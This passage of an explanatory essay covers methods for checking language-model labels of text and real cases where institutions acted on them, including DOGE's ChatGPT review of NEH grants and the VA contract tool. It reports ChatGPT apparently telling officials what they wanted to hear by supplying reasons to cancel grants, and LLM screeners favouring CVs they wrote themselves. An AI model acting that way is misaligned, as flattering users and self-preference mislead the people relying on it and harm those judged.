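If the machine makes too many errors, the basic correction gives a less precise estimate than the human sample alone. This would have been slightly true for the council if its mismatches had been 75 and 35 instead of 60 and 20. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) fixes this by multiplying the machine's labels by a weight λ chosen from the data. With a weight of 0, the machine's labels have no effect, and a weight of 1 gives the basic correction. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased at any fixed weight, even if the machine is biased. For the council, the best weight is about 0.6, which gives 32.4% with a margin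 of 3.1 points, about as precise as 870 human readings.

The correction fixes the total, but no version of it shows which of the machine's 4,000 "opposed" labels are wrong. It also won't help much with small areas, since a ward with 200 responses would have only about ten in the sample.

### Classifiers trained on one person's labels

The council could also train its own small model on its human labels. Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues (2025) did this for search in *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs*, to label documents that new search systems return but the human assessor never saw. They trained a separate add-on to monoT5, an older ranker, for each query, using only the labels of the one assessor who had handled it. Machine learning researchers normally try to avoid fitting a model so closely to one source, but the team did it deliberately because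 each classifier has to predict what that assessor would have said.

About 128 labels per query were enough to improve on the usual practice of counting unlabelled documents as not relevant. The resulting ranking of search systems correlated with the ranking under human labels at above 0.94. The approach also avoids some of the circularity that critics of machine judges worry about, because a classifier that works for only one query is little use as a search engine.

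The test conditions were fairly favourable, because the researchers chose queries with at least 50 or 100 relevant documents and part of each system's score still came from the assessor's own labels. On one of the three collections, 25% to 30% of the documents that these small-sample classifiers labelled relevant were irrelevant. A classifier like this will also reproduce its assessor's mistakes.

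If the council trains a classifier on the 500 labels, it can't use the same 500 in the ordinary way to correct the total. The classifier will match the labels it was trained on better than it matches the other 9,500, so the correction will be too small. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, avoid this by splitting the labelled texts into parts. With five parts, the council would train on four, measure the errors on the fifth, and repeat until each part had been left out once. Every error then comes from a classifier that wasn't trained on that response. They found this consistently more precise than setting aside one part of the labels for training.

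### Finding where the disagreement is

The council may want to know whether the model's mistakes concentrate on certain kinds of response. In *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis*, Mohtadi and Demartini (2026) describe a way to find out, which they tested on search labels. An embedding model turns each query-document pair into one vector. A clustering program groups vectors that lie close together and puts those that fit no cluster in a separate group. After clustering, the researchers attach the human and machine labels and compute agreement within each cluster. They flag a query if agreement is very high in one of its clusters and very low in another.

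Many clusters consist almost entirely of irrelevant documents, which makes kappa misleadingly low, so the researchers use a different measure, Gwet's AC1. It has the same form as kappa, but for two labels its chance term is

$$p_e=2\pi(1-\pi)$$

where π is the average share of texts that the two readers call relevant. For the two readers in the first section who each marked 5 texts in 100 as relevant and had 2 in common, kappa was only 0.37, but AC1 is 0.93. AC1 may be too generous here, since the readers agreed on only two of the eight texts that either of them called relevant. Someone looking for missed documents would learn more from those eight.

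On the TREC collections from 2019 and 2020, disagreement between people and four models from 2024, including GPT-4o, was concentrated in particular clusters, especially queries that asked for a definition, concerned policy or were ambiguous. These queries are useful for a person to check, although newer models may have trouble with others.

Small clusters can mislead. If the council's 80 mismatches fell at random across 20 equal clusters, the average would be four, but about one cluster would have eight or more. Staff should therefore read some fresh responses from a suspicious cluster before blaming the model. The embedding model can also group texts by topic regardless of a "not", as the NevIR results suggest. A cluster about rent increases might then contain responses both for and against them, and a fault that affects only one side would be hard to see.

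### Editing the text

Staff who have found a group of misread responses can change one thing at a time in them to find what causes the errors. In a paraphrase check, they reword a response without changing its meaning, and the label should stay the same. In a minimal-pair check, they change the detail that decides the meaning, which should change the label.

| Version | Text | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
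| Original | I don't oppose the licence, only the fee. | Not opposed |
| Paraphrase | The licence is fine. My only objection is the fee. | Not opposed |
| Minimal pair | I oppose the licence, not only the fee. | Opposed |

The council needs both checks, because a model that labels everything "not opposed" would pass every paraphrase check but fail every minimal pair. People should label the edited versions as well, because an edit can change more than its writer intended. The same approach works for the prompt, as with the nine wordings of the insurance question.

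Deleting a sentence can show whether an output depends on it. If deleting "only the fee" changes the label, the model was using those words. Testing people this way takes two groups, one for each version, because anyone who has read the full text may remember the deleted sentence. The method can miss a point that a resident makes twice, because deleting either sentence may leave the label unchanged even though the point decided it.

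People are bad at guessing which sentences a model depends on, at least in the reasoning that models write out before answering. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) studied the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 on simple maths problems. They deleted one earlier sentence, had the model regenerate a later one, and used another model to judge whether the later sentence's meaning had changed. They then asked 80 people which of four earlier sentences had caused the change when deleted. People were right 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Even on the questions where they agreed most, the most popular answer was right only about 40% of the time.

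In one example, the earlier sentence that mattered for the later sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters." was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model started to plan its next step instead of stating the length. Most readers would probably pick the earlier sentence that gives the length of the sprints.

The example also shows a limit of the study, because the model could still find the length of the sprints in the original question after the earlier sentence was deleted. And a change in the next sentence doesn't mean the final answer would change. Still, a council officer who reads a model's reasoning to learn why it marked a response "opposed" should test the explanation by deleting the sentence it seems to depend on.

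### Comparing what a word means to people and to a model

Prompts are texts too, and a model may respond to a word in a prompt in ways the user doesn't expect. The council might ask for an "engaging" summary of the consultation and get one that exaggerates the conflict.

Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025), in *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*, built a method for finding such words. It begins with a plain prompt, such as "write an article about cats", and the article *o<sub>w</sub>* that the model writes when the prompt also includes a word *w*, such as "enthusiastic". The method then calculates how the vector for the plain prompt, *e*(*x*), would have to change to make that article more likely:

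$$e_{\text{op}}(w)=\nabla_{e(x)}\log p(o_w\mid x)$$

The resulting direction represents the word's average effect on the model's output over 100 prompts. If the directions for two words nearly coincide, the words affect the output in similar ways. Three people then say whether they would expect asking for one quality to produce the other. The method flags a pair if the directions nearly coincide but all three people find the link unexpected.

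With Llama 3 8B, one of the flagged pairs was "enthusiastic" and "dishonest". The researchers had the model write on many topics with and without the word "enthusiastic", and GPT-4 judged the enthusiastic version more dishonest 97% of the time. That figure compares two versions and doesn't mean that 97% of the articles were dishonest. GPT-4 also often reported effects for pairs that people thought unexpected but that the researchers chose without using the model's directions. It did so 48% of the time on average, compared with 80% for the flagged pairs. The method clearly finds real side effects, but 48% is a fairer baseline than zero for judging the flagged pairs.

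Llama 3 8B is small and old by now, and the calculation requires access to a model's internal numbers, which companies don't usually give. The council can instead have its model write several summaries with and without "engaging" in the prompt, and ask people who don't know which prompt produced which summary to mark the more exaggerated ones. This tests only the words the council already suspects, whereas Jones and colleagues could search through thousands of pairs.

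Words for probability are easier to compare because people can put a number on them. In an example from an article on AIhub, a website about AI research, a model uses "likely" for a chance of about 80%, but a reader takes it to mean about 65%. An institution that publishes forecasts written by a model could avoid the problem by printing the number.

### Rare responses and mistakes that readers share

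A random sample is a poor way to find unusual texts. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 responses come from charities and explain that the licence would force them to close a shelter. A sample of 500 will contain one of them on average, but has a 36% chance of containing none. Even if readers found no serious mistake in 500 responses, as many as 60 of the 10,000 could still contain one.

The council can deal with this by sampling some groups more heavily. It might have people read every response from an organisation, along with a random selection of the rest. When it calculates the total, it has to weight each response to undo the uneven sampling. A response that had a one-in-twenty chance of selection counts for twenty, and one that staff were certain to read counts for one. This works only for groups that staff can identify beforehand. Staff have to read more responses to find unusual ones that look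 like all the others until someone reads them.

Adding more readers of the same kind won't reveal a mistake they all make. If council staff and the model both label a local phrase as hostile when residents mean it as a joke, comparing their labels will show agreement. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect errors the machine shares with the annotators. The correction can't remove these errors either, because it treats the human labels as right. Readers from different backgrounds may catch some of them.

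The council can also check more directly by contacting 50 of the people who responded to the consultation and asking whether they oppose the scheme. This is similar to Bing's use of labels from real searchers. Some will have changed their minds and others won't answer, but the people who do answer know what they meant when they wrote in.

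## Institutions that act on a machine's reading

The invented council tested its model's labels before councillors relied on them, but real institutions don't always. In 2025, US officials used language models to help decide which grants and contracts to cancel, with little sign that they had tested the results. That year, a British government team had 125 people check the labels of a tool that sorts consultation responses.

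### Humanities grants in the United States

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds work in subjects such as history, literature and philosophy. In early April 2025, more than 1,400 grantees learned that their funding, over $100 million in total, had ended. Some of them sued. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, by the judge in the case (McMahon, 2026), describes how officials chose which grants to end.

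Presidential orders that January had told agencies to stop funding diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology". NEH staff responded by rating grants awarded since January 2021 "high", "medium", "low" or "N/A" for their connection to these subjects. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House unit created to cut spending, then took over. Neither had experience reviewing humanities projects. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay", and made lists called "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

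Fox then used ChatGPT to recheck grants that the staff had rated "N/A". He submitted a short description of each one from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" Each answer had to begin with "Yes" or "No", followed by an explanation, and stay under 120 characters. Fox didn't define DEI and didn't know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. He and Cavanaugh never looked at the grant applications.

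ChatGPT rechecked only the grants that staff had cleared. A wrong "yes" could therefore add a grant to the list and put it at risk, but no answer could remove a grant that staff had wrongly rated "high".

These are some of the projects for which it answered "yes":

| Project | ChatGPT's explanation, shortened |
|---|---|
| Documentary on the Colfax Massacre, in which a white mob killed Black people in Louisiana in 1873 | The event affected Black civil rights |
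| Documentary on Jewish women's slave labour in the Holocaust | It covers gender-based violence and overlooked histories |
| New pavilion for a whaling museum | It will be "inclusive and impactful" |
| Recordings of Boston Pops radio concerts, 1958–1979 | Sharing cultural heritage promotes DEI |
| Repairs to the oldest Dutch colonial building in Albany, New York | It celebrates Dutch colonial architecture and culture |
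| Edition of ancient Roman laws | It helps people understand Roman history and law |
| History of the plastics industry and city building codes | The industry influenced city officials |

### How much was misreading?

Some of these labels are faithful answers to a very broad question. The words "at all" cover any connection, however slight, and a film about a racist massacre has an obvious connection to racial equality. Fox agreed with the label, testifying that the film counted as DEI because it focused on "a singular race", so he and ChatGPT gave the text the same operative meaning. Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman, disagreed with both of them. McMahon describes DEI as the view that excluding historically disadvantaged groups is undesirable, which is much narrower than Fox's test. None of them mistook the film's subject, but they used "DEI" in different senses. A definition in the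 prompt would have exposed this difference before anyone lost a grant.

The whaling museum is a less clear case because its description did contain the word "inclusive", though probably in the ordinary sense of suiting all visitors. ChatGPT treated the word as a sign of DEI, as a keyword search might have done.

Other labels are misreadings under any reasonable definition. Dutch settlers were not a marginalised group in colonial Albany. The explanation for the plastics project only repeats part of the description and adds "#DEI".

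The required format may have contributed, because a model that has to start with "Yes" or "No" gives its verdict before it writes any explanation. A reasoning model could work through the question first, but McMahon doesn't say which model Fox used. McMahon's own suggestion is that ChatGPT inferred from the repeated requests that its users wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them. Both explanations are plausible but untested. Someone could test them by asking for the explanation before the verdict, or by asking whether each project is *unrelated* to DEI, much as researchers reversed the question about insurance cover.

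The opinion doesn't show what share of the labels were misreadings. McMahon refers to hundreds of labels based solely on race, gender or another protected trait, and "countless" others with no discernible link to DEI. But she chose her examples to illustrate legal points, so they aren't a representative sample. To estimate the share, people would need to label a random sample of the descriptions, once with the original question and once with a definition.

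Even if ChatGPT had classified every grant correctly, DOGE might have spared few more of them. By Cavanaugh's account, a grant related to DEI could not be on the list to keep, but a grant that ChatGPT judged unrelated to DEI had little protection either. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared only about 40 of those awarded under President Biden. The DEI label was the sole reason for 1,057 terminations, so roughly 400 grants ended for some other reason. McDonald had asked Fox to keep any project whose explanation made clear that it had no DEI component, but Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

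### How the court treated the labels

In May 2026, McMahon ruled for the grantees on three grounds:

- DOGE had penalised them for views it thought their projects expressed, which violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.
- It had classified projects by race, religion, sex and other protected traits, which violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection.
- It had no legal authority over the grants, because Congress had given that authority to NEH's chair.

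The judge permanently blocked the government from enforcing the terminations (Bloomberg Government, *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*, 2026). The government had to withdraw its termination letters but did not have to pay the grants immediately (Minnesota Lawyer, *Judge rules DOGE's cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*, 2026). *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, a commentary published that July (Ascher, 2026), mentions no appeal.

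The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. McMahon summed up this defence as "It wasn't me; it was ChatGPT" and rejected it, because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. She found no evidence that Fox or Cavanaugh had meaningfully checked whether the explanations made sense. The government could not name a single grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT. In *Snell*, by contrast, the judge who asked chatbots about "landscaping" did so in a separate opinion that didn't decide the case.

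The accuracy of the labels did not affect this part of the ruling. McMahon wrote that the terminations were unconstitutional because DOGE had set out to eliminate grants it associated with disfavoured ideas. More accurate labels would have helped it do so more efficiently. For Ascher, the main lesson is that language models are tools, so officials remain responsible for what they do with them. Ascher adds that the exchanges with ChatGPT made the government's motive unusually easy to prove, because they included explanations such as "explores a Black-led project" that made it explicit.

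Grantees couldn't challenge a misreading they didn't know about. The termination letter gave the agency's priorities and a presidential order on reducing bureaucracy as reasons, and mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT. McDonald, whose name was on the letters, didn't know that Fox had used a chatbot. The 27 documents the government first submitted to the court didn't reveal it either. It came out only after the court ordered a fuller search, which produced about 3,700 more documents.

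### Contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs

DOGE also used language models at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care and benefits to veterans. A presidential order of February 2025 gave the VA 30 days to review all its contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a DOGE software engineer, told the news organisation ProPublica that he had finished the first version of a tool for the review on his second day in the job. The tool labelled contracts "munchable" if the VA could cancel them.

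ProPublica obtained the code and prompts and showed them to experts in AI and government procurement, who found serious faults. One was that the tool used only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, according to The Independent's *DOGE used flawed AI tool to ‘munch’ Veteran Affairs contracts, report claims*. That is roughly 1,600 words, so even a better model would have missed anything a long contract explained later.

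The tool also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth only thousands of dollars. The tool made up this figure rather than misreading the contracts, but it could have misled anyone who used it to decide which contracts to examine first.

The criterion itself caused other errors. Lavingia had told the model to label as munchable anything that wasn't "directly supporting patient care". beSpacific's *Inside the AI Prompts DOGE Used to “Munch” Contracts*, an extract from ProPublica, reports that the tool therefore gave this label to a contract for internet service, which the VA needs. Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* quotes part of the prompt, which exempted medical-records systems and health-care IT that directly supported patient care. A strict reader could still say that an internet connection supports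 care only indirectly. The label may therefore have been a correct application of a badly chosen criterion, like the label for the Colfax film.

NEH's test for cancelling a grant was very broad ("at all") and the VA's test for keeping a contract was very narrow ("directly"), so both made cancellation more likely in doubtful cases.

The tool's effect on cancellations is unclear. A VA spokesman told ProPublica that employees review each decision several times. VA officials have said they ended nearly 600 contracts after DOGE's review, but they refused to give lawmakers or ProPublica the details. ProPublica also reported that Democrats on the Senate's veterans committee counted 655. The VA could show how well its checks worked by publishing the contracts that the tool marked but staff kept. Lavingia accepts that the tool made mistakes.

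### Consultation responses in the UK

The UK government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Its Incubator for AI, a team that builds software for the civil service, developed a tool called Consult to sort the responses. For each consultation question, Consult lists the common themes. Officials edit the list, and a language model then assigns one or more of the themes to each response. The officials see how common each theme is and can open the responses assigned to it. According to *Consult*, the official record from the UK's science and technology department (DSIT), the tool does not make policy decisions.

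The first live test used a Scottish Government consultation on cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, report that the tool was generally good at matching responses to themes. Scottish officials reviewed all 2,000 responses themselves, according to PublicTechnology's *AI tool for collating consultation responses shows well in first major test* (2025).

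Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports the largest published test, on a consultation about health and disability benefits. The Department for Work and Pensions wanted evidence before deciding whether to use Consult on all the responses. Reviewers checked 87,738 answers to 17 questions. The team then compared the themes Consult had assigned with the reviewers' final choices, using the same *F*<sub>1</sub> score as the experiment on highlighted text. A score of 1 means the choices are identical. If Consult assigns themes A and B, and the reviewer assigns A, B and C, the score is 0.8. The table also includes a third test, on a review of the water industry, from the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*.

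| Consultation | Consult and a reviewer | Two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures (Scotland) | 0.76 | not measured |
| Water industry | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Health and disability benefits | 0.82 | 0.71 |

In the benefits test, reviewers saw Consult's themes first and changed only the ones they thought wrong. With that design, even a mediocre tool would probably agree with people more than people agree with each other, as Consult seems to.

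Suppose two reviewers each accept the tool's themes for 80 responses out of 100 and independently change the other 20. Both accept the tool's themes on only about 64 responses and both change them on about 4, so the reviewers match each other on about 68 at most, while each matches the tool on 80. The tool therefore agrees with each reviewer more often than they agree with each other, even if both would have chosen quite different themes without seeing its suggestions.

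Reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 73% of responses, while two reviewers gave identical themes to 65%. These figures come from different stages of the test. Policy experts gave feedback on the themes between those stages, which may have made the later responses easier to sort. For a fair comparison, some people would have to assign themes without seeing Consult's.

The test better supports the narrower claim that the reviewers' corrections hardly changed the overall picture. When the team ranked the themes by how often they occurred, the average theme moved by half a place, and only four of the 140 common themes moved by three or more places. The Incubator also found no difference in performance on responses from people with and without a disability, an important check for this consultation.

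Less common points could still get lost. Reviewers marked 4.5% of responses "none of the above", meaning that they made a real point that no theme covered. In the main stage of the test, that would be about 3,200 of 70,738 responses. The Incubator reasonably takes the low percentage as a sign that the list included all the common themes. But an official who looked only at the theme counts would miss any unusual objections among those 3,200, including any that raised a problem nobody had considered.

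### Writing for machine readers

Writers also adapt once they know that machines will read their work. Investors increasingly use programs to download and analyse the reports that US companies file with the financial regulator. *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) estimated how much of each company's readership was automated, and found that companies with more machine readers filed reports that were easier for software to process.

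They also found changes in wording. In 2011, two finance researchers published a list of words that are negative in financial writing, and analysts built it into their software. Companies with many machine readers then used fewer of these words relative to negative words from an older, general list. Better news alone should have made both kinds of word rarer.

A manager might, for example, replace "sales declined" with "sales came in below last year's". A person would learn the same thing from either version, but a program that counts listed words could score the second as more positive. The change therefore makes human and machine readings differ more, even if every statement is true. Newer language models take context into account, so this trick probably works less well on them.

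Job applicants can gain a similar advantage without trying to. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that language models screening CVs preferred versions they had written themselves to human-written ones, even after controlling for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own CVs. Simple changes to the screening more than halved the bias. A real employer would usually consider other information too. But applicants cannot know which model an employer uses, so the advantage would go partly to those who happened to use the same one.

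Some writers go further and hide text in a document where software will process it but people won't see it.

### Who answers for the reading?

At NEH, the same officials used the tool and acted on its output. Responsibility is harder to assign when one organisation produces an assessment and another acts on it. The EU's Court of Justice considered such a case in December 2023, involving the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused an applicant a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. The applicant asked how the agency had calculated the credit score, and SCHUFA gave only a general outline. It argued that the details were a trade secret and that the lender had made the decision.

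EU data protection law restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person. The court held that the agency makes such a decision when it calculates a score, if the lender "draws strongly" on that score. Otherwise, the applicant would get no explanation, because the agency could claim that it had decided nothing and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

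SCHUFA's scores are predictions about people, not readings of a text. The same reasoning could still apply to a company that uses a model to score CVs, if employers almost always follow its scores. It wouldn't normally apply to Consult, which doesn't produce decisions about individual people.

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. These include many systems used in hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits, so the requirement might well cover a model whose summaries of care records influence who gets help. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and overrule it. They must also stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

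This duty was to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

### Do human reviewers catch misreadings?

Oversight of this kind helps only if reviewers notice mistakes. Consult's reviewers changed the themes for 27% of responses, so they noticed some. They added 19,047 themes and removed 6,498, so in their view the tool's main error was leaving themes out. The median check took only 19 seconds, but many responses were just a few dozen words long, and reviewers spent more time on longer ones. The test can't measure how many mistakes they missed, because nobody knew in advance which themes were wrong.

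Experiments suggest that reviewers miss a lot. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label texts that could reasonably take more than one label, and showed some of them a language model's suggestions. People who saw the suggestions weren't faster, but they felt more confident and their labels shifted strongly towards the model's. The model also appeared more accurate when the researchers scored it against labels made with its help. The Consult figures could be too high for the same reason. But accepting a suggestion on such a text isn't necessarily a mistake, since the model's label may be as defensible as the person's own.

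Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate breast X-rays and gave them suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Each X-ray had a correct rating, and the researchers deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right but only 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Reading an X-ray is very different from reading a grant description, but the result suggests that expertise reduces the effect of wrong suggestions without removing it.

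Reviewers also need a reason to look for mistakes. Fox testified that he was trying to find more grants to terminate, so a wrong "yes" from ChatGPT helped him. McDonald did notice bad explanations, and testified that one of them "mischaracterizes the grant". But he had no real power to overrule DOGE, so he could catch a misreading and still not prevent the decision based on it.

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies require. Green warns that these policies can even make matters worse, because officials can justify adopting faulty tools by saying that someone will check the results. He would instead require agencies to show that human oversight works for a particular tool before they use it. Ascher similarly argues that agencies should use language models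 only for work that accountable officials can meaningfully check.

An agency could meet that standard by planting false labels, as Dietz and colleagues suggested for search assessors, and counting how many its reviewers correct. It could also have people label a random sample without seeing the machine's answers, as in the sampling audits described earlier. If reviewers correct only half of the planted errors, the agency should assume they miss about half of the real ones, and probably more if the planted errors are easier to spot.
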